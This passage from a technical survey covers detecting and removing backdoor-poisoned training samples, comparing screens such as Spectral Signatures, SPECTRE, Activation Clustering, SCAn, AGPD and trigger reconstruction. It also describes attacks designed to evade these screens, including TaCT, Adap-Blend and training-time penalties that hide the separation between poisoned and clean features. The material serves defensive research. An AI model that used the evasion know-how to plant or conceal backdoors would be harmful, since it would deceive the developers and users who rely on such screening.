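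Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) defined this separation precisely in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and measure each sample along the direction in which the class's features vary most. The groups are separable if there is a cut-off distance t such that less than a share ε of the clean samples lie further than t from the class mean, and less than a share ε of the poisoned samples lie nearer. This condition is weaker than the word "separable" suggests, because if 10% of a class is poisoned, almost as many clean samples as poisoned ones can lie beyond the cut-off.

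### Why training would separate the groups

Tran and colleagues argue that the trigger alone is strong evidence for the target label, so training rewards features that amplify it. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, add that the network gives clean and poisoned samples the same label for different reasons. It classifies a real bird as "bird" because of its beak and feathers, and a poisoned airplane as "bird" because of the trigger combined with airplane features. The network still has to tell ordinary airplanes from birds, so the poisoned airplanes should retain some airplane features. It has no comparable reason to separate birds in flight from birds on branches, because both have the same label.

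Experiments support the idea that a backdoored network processes the trigger separately from the rest of the image. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) poisoned GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, with 200 altered images from a single class, 0.5% of the training set. With the trigger added, the network classified 54.6% of images from all classes as the target class. It also classified 98.7% of images that showed the trigger but no traffic sign as the target class.

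Tran and colleagues compared the largest singular value of a class's features, which measures their spread along the main direction, before and after adding poisoned images. Adding airplanes labelled "bird" raised it from 1,194 to 1,613, and adding cars labelled "cat" raised it from 1,017 to 1,884. When they analysed the raw pixels in the same way, the signal was too weak to detect.

Training doesn't require a network to separate poisoned samples from clean ones, because the loss measures only how well its predictions match the assigned labels. A network that gave identical features to real birds and to poisoned airplanes labeled "bird" would classify both as "bird" and have an equally low error. Separation is a common by-product of training, but an attacker may be able to prevent it.

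### One score along one direction

Spectral Signatures, the screen of Tran and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Train an inspection model on the suspect data.
2. For each label, compute the features R(x) of every sample and their mean R̄.
3. Find v, the direction of greatest variation in the class, by singular value decomposition.
4. Give each sample the outlier score τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring samples from each class, 1.5 times as many as the defender's upper limit on the number of poisoned samples.
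6. Train a new model from scratch on the rest.

Suppose the features are two numbers and 10% of a class is poisoned. Among the clean samples, both numbers average 0 and have a variance of 1. The poisoned samples have the same spread, but their second number averages 5. The class mean of the second number is then 0.5, and its variance is 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 5² = 3.25. The first number still has a variance of 1, so v points along the second. A typical clean sample scores (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25, and a typical poisoned sample scores (5 − 0.5)² = 20.25.

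In general, a poisoned group at distance Δ from the clean group adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in its own direction. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, Tran and colleagues prove that the groups are separable whenever

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

This requires a distance of 7.7 standard deviations for a class that is 10% poisoned and 24.5 for one that is 1% poisoned. The bound is conservative, since 5 was enough in the example, but rarer poison does have to lie further away.

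The original 2018 experiments used CIFAR-10 with triggers that were a single pixel, an X or an L. The attacker added 250 or 500 images to a target class of 5,000. In the reported runs with 250 images, the trigger worked between 74% and 99.8% of the time before screening. After one round of removal and retraining, it worked about as often as on a network trained on clean data. In the hardest case, an attack on "bird" with 250 images, the screen missed 57 of them, but the success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. The method also removed every poisoned car image from a deliberately varied class, "pets", which combined cats and dogs.

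Spectral Signatures does not determine whether a dataset is poisoned or which class is the target. The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples without knowing whether there are any. With a limit of 500, the algorithm removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in all, and at least 7,000 of these are clean if the limit is correct. With the same limit, it would also remove 7,500 images from an unpoisoned dataset.

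*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that leaves far less separation. In the paper's test of Spectral Signatures against this attack, the screen flagged 135 images in a target class that contained 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of source and target classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned. In the best case, the screen found almost half of the poisoned images, even though the experimenters had limited the search to the target class. Researchers have nonetheless continued to develop Spectral Signatures, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

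### When clean variation hides the poison

In the worked example, the poison created the main direction of variation. Now suppose the first number has a variance of 9 instead of 1, perhaps because it reflects the background of the picture. The main direction then follows the first number, since 9 is more than 3.25. Poisoned and clean samples do not differ in that number, so their scores are alike and the screen cannot separate them, even though they are as far apart as before.

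*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this is common in real features and tried to correct it by whitening the data. Whitening rescales the features so that the clean samples vary equally in every direction. Here, it divides the first number by 3. The first number's variance becomes 1, the second's stays at 3.25, and the main direction again points to the poisoned samples.

The difficulty is that the defender does not know which samples are clean. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class would also divide the second number by √3.25, which gives both numbers a variance of 1 and erases the signal. After such whitening, as *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains, the main direction is arbitrary and finds the poison only by chance. SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics to estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance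 Σ̂ that the clean samples would have on their own. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Project the features of the class onto their k main directions.
2. Estimate μ̂ and Σ̂ robustly.
3. Whiten every sample, h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
4. Score the whitened samples, and remove the highest-scoring ones, 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples.

The first step keeps only k directions because the number of samples needed for robust estimation grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of features and ε is the fraction of samples that are poisoned. With 4,096 features and 10% poison, that is 1.7 billion samples, ignoring constant factors, and a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. But keeping too few directions can discard the one that separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones, so Hayase and colleagues try many values of k and choose the one that gives the highest average outlier score.

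For the score itself, the simplest options are a sample's squared length, which counts all directions equally, and its squared position along the main direction alone. Each works for some attacks. SPECTRE uses a compromise called the quantum entropy score:

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here Σ̃ is the second-moment matrix of the whitened samples, I is the identity matrix and ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ̃. With α = 0 the score is the squared length divided by k, and as α grows the score approaches the position along the main direction. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4. In one attack, their score left no poisoned samples in the data, while scoring by the main direction alone left 118.

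In the 2021 SPECTRE experiments, the poisoned images were CIFAR-10 trucks labeled as deer. With a single-pixel trigger and 500 poisoned images, Spectral Signatures reduced the attack success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 250 images it barely helped, leaving the rate at 88%. (Tran and colleagues had removed most of the poison with 250 images, but they used other classes and triggers.) With 125 images, screening raised the success rate from 63% to 83% because it removed clean deer and left the poison. SPECTRE kept the rate at or below 0.4% in all these cases, and also when the attacker divided the poison among several triggers so that no single direction carried the whole signal. Against one such attack with 125 poisoned images, the screen found none without whitening, 37 when whitening used the ordinary covariance, and 123 when it used the robust covariance.

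SPECTRE infers the target class by computing the average outlier score for every class and choosing the class with the highest average. This picked the right class for every attack with a success rate above 33%. But some class always has the highest average, so SPECTRE names a target even for an unpoisoned dataset. The experiments also based the number of samples to remove on the true number of poisoned samples, which a real defender would not know, although the results are reportedly not sensitive to this choice.

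### Two clusters in each class

Activation Clustering, a screen by Chen and colleagues, looks for the two groups directly. It trains a network on the suspect data and collects the last hidden layer's features for each class. It then reduces each sample's features to ten numbers by independent component analysis, a method for finding statistically independent signals in data, and uses k-means clustering to divide each class into two clusters.

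The algorithm returns two clusters whether or not the class is poisoned, so detecting poisoning requires a further test. Chen and colleagues propose three tests.

The first is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the other cluster. The sample's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the class's score is the average over its samples. A value near 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart, and a value near 0 means they overlap. If the class's score is above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, the defender treats the class as poisoned and the smaller cluster as the poison.

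The relative size of the clusters is another clue. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while a class with 15% of its samples poisoned split into clusters of 15% and 85%. The defender can therefore flag any cluster smaller than the largest share of the class an attacker could plausibly have poisoned.

The third test, exclusionary reclassification, takes the most computation. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify that cluster's samples. The network should assign most clean samples their existing label. It should assign poisoned samples to their source class, because it has never learned the trigger. The defender flags the cluster if l/p is below 1, where l is the number of samples assigned their existing label and p is the number assigned to the most common other class.

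The 2018 experiments covered handwritten digits, American traffic signs and film reviews. The attacker added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. Clustering separated the poisoned signs and reviews perfectly, and the poisoned digits with 99.97% accuracy when 10% of the data was poisoned. Clustering the digits' raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, which again shows how much the inspection model contributes.

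Separating the two groups was easier than deciding whether a class contained two groups at all. Across ten classes, each tested once with poison and once without, silhouette scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 with poison and from 0.07 to 0.11 without. A threshold of 0.15 catches seven of the ten poisoned classes and flags no clean ones, while a threshold of 0.10 catches nine but also flags three clean ones. Exclusionary reclassification did better, with values of at most 0.13 for poisoned classes and at least 3.5 for clean ones. These dirty-label experiments could not show its weakness against clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned pictures really do belong to the target class. The new network would probably assign them to that class, and the test would pass them as clean.

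A person can also inspect the clusters. Chen and colleagues averaged the images in each image cluster and extracted the main topics from each cluster of reviews. The topics of the poisoned cluster included the signature and words such as "good" and "fun", which are odd in negative reviews.

Results on CIFAR-10 were less encouraging. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that features do not separate well under subtle triggers such as a single pixel. In the tests by Hayase and colleagues, clustering left the success rate of a single-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images at 82%, where Spectral Signatures had reduced it to 0.4%. A shift in one direction can be clear when a screen measures along it and still be too small to determine how k-means divides the class. (The comparison was somewhat hard on clustering, because the experimenters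 removed a random selection from the suspect cluster rather than all of it.)

Cluster Impurity, which Xiang, Miller and Kesidis introduced in 2019, changes both halves of this procedure. It fits a Gaussian mixture model to the features of each class, which models them as a mix of Gaussian clusters and uses the data to determine how many there are. It then blurs the images slightly and counts how many in each cluster change their predicted class. Blurring should destroy a faint trigger, so that the network classifies poisoned airplanes as airplanes again but still classifies most real birds as birds. A cluster is suspect if many of its predictions change, and a defender who finds no suspect clusters can accept the dataset. The method also assumes that slight blurring removes the trigger, which would not be true of a tennis ball pasted into a picture.

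### Triggers tied to a source class

Tang and colleagues noticed that in the attacks used in these early tests, the trigger worked on images from almost any class, so the network could respond to it and ignore the rest of the picture. They built an attack called TaCT, in which the trigger is meant to work only on images from a chosen source class, so the network has to combine the trigger with the content of the picture. In one version, the network classified 97% of source-class images with the trigger as the target class, but only 12% of images from other classes.

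Under TaCT, the poisoned and clean samples of the target class overlapped in a two-dimensional view of the features. Tang and colleagues infected 1,376 networks on GTSRB and set Activation Clustering's threshold so that it caught 95% of the poisoned classes. At that setting, it flagged no clean classes against ordinary attacks but 77.5% of them against TaCT. On CIFAR-10, the figure rose from 0 to 21.1%.

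Their own screen, SCAn, uses information from the other classes. It assumes that the features r of a clean sample in class t are the sum of two parts:

r = μₜ + e

The first part, μₜ, is the identity of the class, such as whose face is in the picture. The second, e, is variation such as pose or lighting, which SCAn assumes has the same distribution in every class. Faces and traffic signs fit this description well, but it is less clear that birds vary in the same way as trucks.

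SCAn estimates the covariance S of the variation from a set of trusted clean samples. It then describes each class in two ways, with one centre μₜ or with two centres μ₁ and μ₂, and in both cases with the same covariance S around each centre. To find the two centres, it assigns the samples to two groups at random, computes the centres, reassigns the samples by means of the best dividing plane, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A likelihood-ratio test compares the two descriptions:

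Jₜ = Σ [(r − μₜ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μₜ) − (r − μⱼ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μⱼ)]

The sum runs over all samples in the class, and μⱼ is the centre of the sample's group. J measures how much the total squared distance falls when two centres are used instead of one, in units of normal variation. Two centres fit any class somewhat better than one, so SCAn compares the classes with each other. It standardises J, subtracts the median over all classes and divides by a robust measure of their spread. SCAn flags a class as contaminated if the result exceeds e² ≈ 7.39, where e is now the base of natural logarithms. If no class exceeds this threshold, the defender can declare the dataset clean. Within a contaminated class, one of the two groups is the poison, so the defender can use SCAn to answer all three questions.

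In the tests where Activation Clustering flagged 77.5% of clean classes, SCAn flagged 0.15%, and on CIFAR-10 it flagged none. The set of clean samples SCAn uses could be as small as 0.3% of the dataset, and SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean samples in each class were poisoned.

The comparison between classes fails if too many of them are targets. When clean samples made up 1% of the data, SCAn began to miss targets once an attacker used eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class. More clean data helped as long as fewer than half the classes were targets. Tang and colleagues argue that an attack on more than half of them would be easy to notice. On ImageNet, such an attack lowered clean accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4%. But a defender with no clean copy of the data could not measure the drop in accuracy.

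### The direction of the gradients

*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2023) looks for the separation in activation gradients instead. A backdoored network may give poisoned airplanes and real birds nearly the same features, but the pictures are very different, so the network should have to push them toward those features in different directions. The activation gradient is meant to capture this direction. It records how strongly the score for the sample's label would respond to a small change in each channel of an inner layer.

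Their screen, AGPD, needs at least one trusted clean sample per class, which serves as a reference x₀. For every sample of the class, the screen measures the angle between its gradient and the reference's. It finds the sample x* with the largest angle and measures all the angles again from there. The dispersion of the class is

ρ = √(average of (cos θ₀ − cos θ*)²)

where θ₀ and θ* are a sample's angles to x₀ and x*. If all gradients point the same way, ρ is 0. If they form two opposite groups, it is 2. As in SCAn, a class is a target if its dispersion stands out from the median by more than 7.39 units of robust spread. When no class stands out, AGPD also applies a fixed limit of 0.3, so that it can recognise an attack on all classes at once.

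To clean a target class, AGPD gives each sample the score

s = (1 − cos θ*) / [(1 − cos θ*) + (1 − cos θ₀)]

which is near 1 for gradients like the reference's and near 0 for those like x*. It removes the samples with a score below 0.05, recomputes the angles and repeats, until the distribution of scores has settled. The screen examines every layer of the network in this way and uses the one with the most conspicuous class.

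On CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates of 10%, or 5% for clean-label attacks, AGPD found an average of 96.7% of the poisoned samples over twelve attacks and flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. The gradients separated clean and poisoned samples better than the features did. For an attack that blends a faint picture into each image, the silhouette score of the two groups was 0.485 in the features and 0.696 in the gradients.

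The six screens differ in what the defender has to supply and in whether they can find a dataset clean.

| Screen | Sign of poison | What the defender supplies | Can it declare a dataset clean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | High scores along the main direction | An upper limit on the number of poisoned samples | No |
| SPECTRE | High scores after whitening | The assumed amount of poison | No |
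| Activation Clustering | Two distinct clusters | A threshold or a largest plausible share | Yes |
| Cluster Impurity | A cloud whose predictions change when the images are blurred | A threshold | Yes |
| SCAn | Two centres fit much better than one | Trusted clean samples | Yes |
| AGPD | Widely scattered gradient directions | At least one trusted clean sample per class | Yes |

### When the poison is no longer a minority

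Yuan and colleagues also tested three of the older screens, and the results look very poor for two of them. Activation Clustering found no poisoned samples in any of the ten CIFAR-10 attacks with a single target class, and Spectral Signatures found fewer than 30% of them in each attack. Much of this poor performance has little to do with whether the poisoned samples are separable.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, about half of the target class is poisoned. Yuan and colleagues suspect that Activation Clustering failed at this rate because it treats the smaller cluster as the poisoned one. Their other results fit this explanation. When they spread the same amount of poison over five target classes, so that it made up about a sixth of each, Activation Clustering found 80% to 99.7% of it in the four attacks that used a single trigger.

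Judging by its figures, Spectral Signatures removed about 15% of the target class, so with half of the class poisoned it could find at most about 30% of the poison. Under TaCT it came close to that limit, and about 99% of the images it removed were poisoned. In a clean-label attack that poisoned half of the class, it removed about 750 images, all of them clean. When two groups are equally large, the class mean lies between them, and a high score no longer indicates which group a sample belongs to.

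SCAn, by contrast, does worse when there is less poison. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it caught all the TaCT samples. But in a separate test by Yuan and colleagues with 120 backdoored networks, it named the right target class in fewer than 20% of cases when the rate was 1%. It also found nothing when half of the classes were targets, as one would expect from a method that relies on the median.

### Attacks that remove the separation

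Chen and colleagues argued in 2018 that their screen would be hard to evade, because an attacker who can only contribute data would have to make poisoned samples resemble the target class in the features of a network whose design and training the defender chooses. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) showed that an attacker who also controls the training can evade such screens. This attacker adds a penalty during training whenever a second network can tell poisoned from clean samples by their features. On CIFAR-10, filtering the data with Spectral Signatures reduced the success rate of an ordinary attack to 1.5%, but the new attack still succeeded 97.3% of the time. With Activation Clustering, the figures were 1.9% and 96.2%.

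The attack proves that a network can have a working backdoor without visible separation in its features. This matters to someone who receives a finished model and uses it to search the data. A defender who holds the data trains the inspection model and would not add the attack's penalty, so the result does not describe that defender's situation.

TaCT was a step towards the same result by changing only the training data. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) went further, with poisoned data designed so that ordinary training leaves the two groups close together. One of its attacks, Adap-Blend, breaks the assumption that the network responds to the trigger strongly and in isolation. Weakening that response appears to make the attack less successful. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, Adap-Blend succeeded 66% of the time, while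 the other nine single-target attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time.

Even so, at a poisoning rate of 10%, SCAn found 99.2% of the Adap-Blend samples and AGPD found 89.3%. The poisoned and clean groups overlapped but were not identical, and a statistical test can detect a small difference when there are 5,000 poisoned samples. The test may fail with fewer, and Yang and colleagues report that SCAn could not identify the target class for Adap-Blend at 1% or TaCT at 2%. SCAn failed on CTRL, a clean-label attack, even at 5%, while AGPD found 99.8% of the CTRL samples. SCAn apparently failed because these samples do not separate from clean ones in the features at all.

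The defender's choice of inspection model offers some protection against an attacker who tailors the poison to a particular screen. Tang and colleagues trained 100 networks on identical data, changing only the random starting values. The covariance S differed between two of these networks by about as much as its own size, so an attacker could not predict the covariance that SCAn would use. They also ran an automatic search for a trigger that SCAn would miss, but it had made no progress after 10,000 rounds and a month of computing. But Adap-Blend weakens a general tendency of training, so an attacker using it does not need to predict the features of any particular network.

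## Reconstructing the trigger to find the attack, the target class and the samples

The screens described so far look for the mark that a trigger leaves on a network's features. Xiang and colleagues try to recover the trigger itself from a network trained on the suspect data. With the recovered pattern, their 2020 screen decides whether the dataset is poisoned, names the target class and picks out the samples to remove, all without trusted clean samples. They designed it for triggers that are hard to see and that the attacker adds to the pixel values:

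poisoned image = clip(x + v)

Here x is the original image and v is the trigger, which is the same for every image. Clipping keeps pixel values within their valid range.

### Adding and subtracting the pattern

A tiny change is usually enough to make a network misclassify one particular picture. Finding one change that makes it assign nearly all the pictures of a class to another given class is much harder, and that change normally has to be large. But if a backdoored network has learned to classify airplanes with a faint pattern as birds, adding that pattern to all the airplane pictures makes it classify most of them as birds. If the same small perturbation works on most airplanes, it is therefore a sign of a backdoor, provided that other pairs of classes need much larger perturbations.

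The idea comes from *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020), which tested a detector for finished models on separate clean images. A defender who holds the training set can use the images labelled "airplane" instead. If "bird" is the only target class, a dirty-label attack gives every poisoned image the label "bird", so the airplane class is clean, although the defender doesn't know this.

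The second idea is to undo the attack by subtracting the pattern from every image labelled "bird". A poisoned airplane becomes an ordinary airplane again, and the network will most likely classify it as one. A real bird still looks like a bird if the pattern is faint, so the images whose predicted class changes are the suspects.

### The search for a pattern

Take a possible source class s and target class t. Let Dₛ and Dₜ be the training images with those labels, and f(x) the class that the network predicts. The search looks for a pattern v that solves this problem:

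maximise the share of Dₜ with f(x − v) ≠ t
subject to: the share of Dₛ with f(x + v) = t is at least π, and the size of v is at most Δ

Xiang and colleagues set π to 95%. They could not solve the problem in this form, because the shares change in jumps as images switch class, which leaves no gradient to follow, and because nobody knows a suitable Δ in advance. They replaced the shares with smooth quantities:

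J(v) = average over Dₜ of log(1 − pₜ(x − v)) + λ · average over Dₛ of log pₜ(x + v)

Here pₜ is the probability that the network gives to class t, and λ is normally 1. The search starts from v = 0, takes small steps that increase J, and stops as soon as v moves 95% of Dₛ to class t. Because v grows from zero, stopping early keeps it small and replaces the limit Δ.

The detector for finished models has no subtraction term and doesn't need one, because it has no samples to remove. For cleansing, the term proved essential. When the trigger was a faint chessboard pattern covering the whole image, a search without the term recovered only patches of the pattern. Adding the patches was enough to move source-class images to the target class, but subtracting them left most of the trigger in place, and the screen found none of the poisoned images. Across six triggers, the screen found between 0 and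 96% of the poisoned images without the term, and between 83% and 98.6% with it.

The inspection model also has to learn the trigger in its original form, so Xiang and colleagues trained it without the usual random crops and flips, which might have taught it a shifted or resized version.

If the screen declares an attack with target t̂ and recovered pattern v̂, the cleansing rule is to remove every image x labelled t̂ for which

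f(x − v̂) ≠ t̂

### Is one perturbation unusually small?

The defender doesn't know the source or target class, so the screen runs the search for every ordered pair of classes. With ten classes, this gives 90 perturbations. The size of a perturbation v, written ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The screen computes the reciprocal of each size, r = 1/‖v‖, so that unusually small perturbations stand out as large values instead of crowding together near zero.

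For each candidate target class c, the screen sets aside the nine reciprocals for pairs that end in c and fits a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers, to the other 81. The fitted curve is the null distribution, the spread of values expected without a backdoor. The screen has to set aside all nine because the attacker may have used several source classes, and because a trigger built for one source class often works on others too.

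Let G(r) be the share of the null distribution below r. The probability that the largest of nine ordinary reciprocals would reach the observed maximum is

p_c = 1 − G(r_max)⁹

The screen computes this for all ten classes and takes the smallest value, p_min. Since the smallest of ten probabilities is often low by chance, it makes a second correction:

p = 1 − (1 − p_min)¹⁰

It declares an attack if p is below 0.05. The target is the class with the smallest p_c, and the pair with the largest reciprocal gives one of the source classes.

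Suppose the largest reciprocal lies at the 99.9th percentile of the null. Then p_c is 1 − 0.999⁹, or about 0.009, which looks convincing on its own. After the second correction, p is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰, or about 0.086, and the screen declares no attack. At the 99.99th percentile, p is about 0.009 and the screen declares an attack. The cutoff for declaring an attack is close to the 99.94th percentile.

81 values are too few to check directly where that percentile lies, so the result depends on the gamma distribution being right far out in its tail. The formulas also treat the 90 reciprocals as independent, although all of them come from a single network and many of the pairs share a class. These problems don't matter for some attacks, such as the chessboard trigger, which gave p-values below 10⁻³²³, too small for the computer to represent. But a small cross-shaped trigger gave p-values as high as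 0.018 when Xiang and colleagues varied π between 82% and 98%, so a modest error in the tail could have changed the decision in that case.

### Eighteen attacks and two networks

The main experiments used six triggers on CIFAR-10: the chessboard, a second image-wide grid, a cross, a square, an L and a set of four altered pixels. Xiang and colleagues used each trigger with one, three and nine source classes, adding 500 to 600 poisoned images per attack. They trained a wide and a compact version of the same network on each of the 18 poisoned sets.

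The screen detected every attack with both networks and identified the correct target class each time. It also falsely detected an attack in one of the twelve networks trained on clean data, but all twelve were trained on the same dataset, so this result is weak evidence about false alarms on other datasets. After cleansing and retraining, no attack succeeded more than 4.9% of the time. In the worst case, the screen discarded about 1,000 clean images, which made up 21% of the clean images in the target class but only 2% of the dataset. The retrained networks were about as accurate as those trained on clean data.

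Xiang and colleagues compared their screen with Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and Cluster Impurity, and gave all three considerable help. For the detection test, they tuned the thresholds of Activation Clustering and Cluster Impurity to catch as many attacks as possible without flagging a clean network. (Spectral Signatures does not decide whether a dataset is poisoned.) Activation Clustering still missed more than half of the attacks with the wide network, and Cluster Impurity missed all of them. For cleansing, they ran Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering as if the defender already knew that an attack existed and which class was the target. They also set Spectral Signatures to remove 1,000 images, nearly twice the number of poisoned ones.

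The table counts the attacks, out of 18, whose success rate was 5% or less after cleansing and retraining.

| Screen | Wide network | Compact network | Help from the experimenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 12 | 3 | The target class and the number of images to remove |
| Activation Clustering | 11 | 9 | The target class |
| Cluster Impurity | 0 | 16 | A tuned threshold |
| Trigger reconstruction | 18 | 18 | None |

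The first two screens did worse on the compact network because its features hardly separated clean from poisoned images, while the wide network's features separated them visibly. Cluster Impurity failed for a different reason. It describes each cluster with a full covariance matrix, which has more than 131,000 parameters for the wide network's 512 features, while a class has about 5,500 images. Its rule for choosing the number of clusters penalises extra parameters, so it always chose one cluster per class and could not separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

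Thresholds don't carry over between networks either. Chen and colleagues suggested a silhouette score between 0.10 and 0.15 as the sign of a poisoned class. The highest score in each wide network trained on clean CIFAR-10 was between 0.35 and 0.52, so their threshold would have flagged every clean network.

Trigger reconstruction does not require the features to form separate groups. It also worked when Xiang and colleagues switched to two newer network designs, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet, detecting all six attacks they tried on each and raising no false alarms.

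It also does not require the poisoned samples to be a minority. In a test on CIFAR-100, Xiang and colleagues added 600 poisoned images to a class of 500, so that 55% of the class was poisoned. The screen found 93.5% of the poisoned images and removed 5.2% of the clean ones in the class. Activation Clustering would probably have done badly, since it treats the smaller cluster as poisoned.

### Which triggers can it subtract?

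All six triggers in the main experiments were additive and faint. To test a stronger one, Xiang and colleagues increased the chessboard trigger's pixel changes from 1 to 9 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The grid is plainly visible from 7 steps on. The screen still detected every attack and identified the right target class, but the share of poisoned images it found fell from 95.8% to 71.3%, which would leave about 170 of 600 in the training set. The search probably stops early because a weaker copy of a strong trigger is enough to get source-class images classified as the target class. Subtracting that copy would then leave part of the trigger behind.

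An attacker can also calculate a trigger that pushes images towards the target class even without poisoning, which makes the backdoor easier to learn. Xiang and colleagues built one to make a network classify frogs as deer. The screen detected the attack easily and found 96.4% of the poisoned images. After retraining, the trigger worked on 6.7% of frogs, compared with 10.1% in a network trained without poisoned images.

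A trigger that replaces pixels is harder to handle because no small common v describes it. A pasted tennis ball, for example, changes the pixel values by an amount that depends on what it covers. In the tests on traffic signs, the trigger was a yellow square meant to imitate a sticker, but the experimenters added it to the pixel values, whereas a real sticker would hide what lies beneath. Xiang and colleagues developed a separate detector for visible objects. It relies on such triggers working in different positions and tolerating some distortion, and it measures the largest share of a class that a reconstructed pattern can move to another class. The detector checks trained models and doesn't clean data.

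*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) retested the older detector for finished models on a wider range of triggers, choosing the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked. On CIFAR-10, with every other class as a source, the detector caught the chessboard and a single altered pixel in all 50 runs. It never caught a small patch that replaced pixels, and it caught a slight warping of the image in 46% of runs. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of the runs on clean networks. These figures are for a detector with 100 clean images per class and no subtraction term, so they don't directly measure the 2020 screen. But the screen uses the same additive model of the trigger and the same test on perturbation sizes, and its clean record rests on far fewer kinds of attack.

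Clean-label attacks defeat the cleansing rule by design. If a poisoned image labeled "bird" really shows a bird, subtracting the trigger doesn't change the prediction, so the image stays in the training set. The defender may still learn from the size of the perturbation that "bird" is a target class.

### Several targets, two classes or a thousand

The null distribution assumes a single target class. In an all-to-all attack on ten classes, nine of the 81 reference reciprocals for each tested class belong to backdoored pairs. They widen the fitted distribution, so the tested class may no longer stand out.

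Small numbers of classes cause a similar problem. With two classes there are only two ordered pairs, and after setting one aside the screen would have to fit a distribution to a single number. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, therefore replaced the comparison between classes with a statistic that each class provides on its own. Take two random images X and Y from one class, and find the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify X. The statistic, called expected transferability (ET), is the probability that this perturbation also works on Y. The two images are interchangeable, which leads to

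ET = 1/2 + 1/2 · (P_both − P_neither)

P_both is the probability that each image's perturbation works on the other, and P_neither is the probability that neither does. Without a backdoor, the smallest perturbation usually works only on the image it was made for, so P_neither is large and ET stays below 1/2. With a backdoor, the search tends to find the trigger for both images, and ET rises towards 1. The threshold of 1/2 applies to every dataset and any number of target classes. The method needs clean images, and it identifies only which classes are targets.

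The 2020 screen is slow when there are many classes. On CIFAR-10 the 90 searches together took an average of 46 minutes with the wide network, slightly less than ordinary training. At that speed, the 9,900 class pairs of CIFAR-100 would take about three and a half days, and the thousand classes of ImageNet almost a year. Xiang and colleagues call this the method's bottleneck. *L-RED* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) offered a search that needs less computation, also for finished models, which detected 56 of 60 attacks on CIFAR-10 with two clean images per class.

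### Reading the trigger from gradients

Before the 2020 screen, Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, had also recovered the trigger from a network trained on suspect data, without trusted clean samples. They used the input gradient, which measures how strongly the network's error responds to a small change in each pixel. They argued that a backdoored network contains neurons that have large weights and respond only to the trigger, so the gradient for a poisoned image should be large where the trigger is.

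Single gradients are too noisy to show this, so Chan and Ong combine all those of a class. They model each gradient as

z = θμ + g

where μ is the trace of the trigger, θ is 1 for poisoned images and 0 for clean ones, and g is random noise of equal strength η in every direction. If a share ε of the class is poisoned, the average of zzᵀ is εμμᵀ + ηI. Its largest eigenvalue belongs to the direction of μ, so the main direction of the gradients shows the trigger. In the experiments, the recovered images did resemble the real triggers. This is close to what Spectral Signatures does with features, and uneven variation among the clean samples can mislead it in the same way.

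To find the target class, the method measures every sample of a class along that direction and splits the results into two clusters. The clusters are far apart in the target class but nearly the same in a clean class. To find the source class, it recomputes the gradients using each of the other classes in turn as the correct label. The trace of the trigger is strongest for the true source, because without the trigger the model would assign the image to that class.

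Chan and Ong tested two triggers, a faint overlaid picture and a single altered pixel, on each of nine pairs of classes. The method identified the right source and target in all 18 cases. It found between 84% and 100% of the poisoned samples, while Activation Clustering found as few as 6%. Chan and Ong then added the recovered trigger to images of other classes, gave the flagged samples their original labels, and trained the network for one more round. The network's accuracy on source-class images carrying the trigger rose from below 17% to at least 81%. All 18 datasets were poisoned, so these experiments don't test whether the method can identify a clean one.

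### Cleansing with features learned without labels

*Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (Wang, Karami et al., 2022) describes a way to remove poisoned samples without reconstructing the trigger. A network learns a backdoor because of the false labels, so the method trains its inspection model without labels. It uses SimCLR, which makes two altered copies of each picture and trains the network to give them features similar to each other and different from those of other pictures. The features of a poisoned airplane picture labeled "bird" then resemble those of other airplanes, so the label looks wrong.

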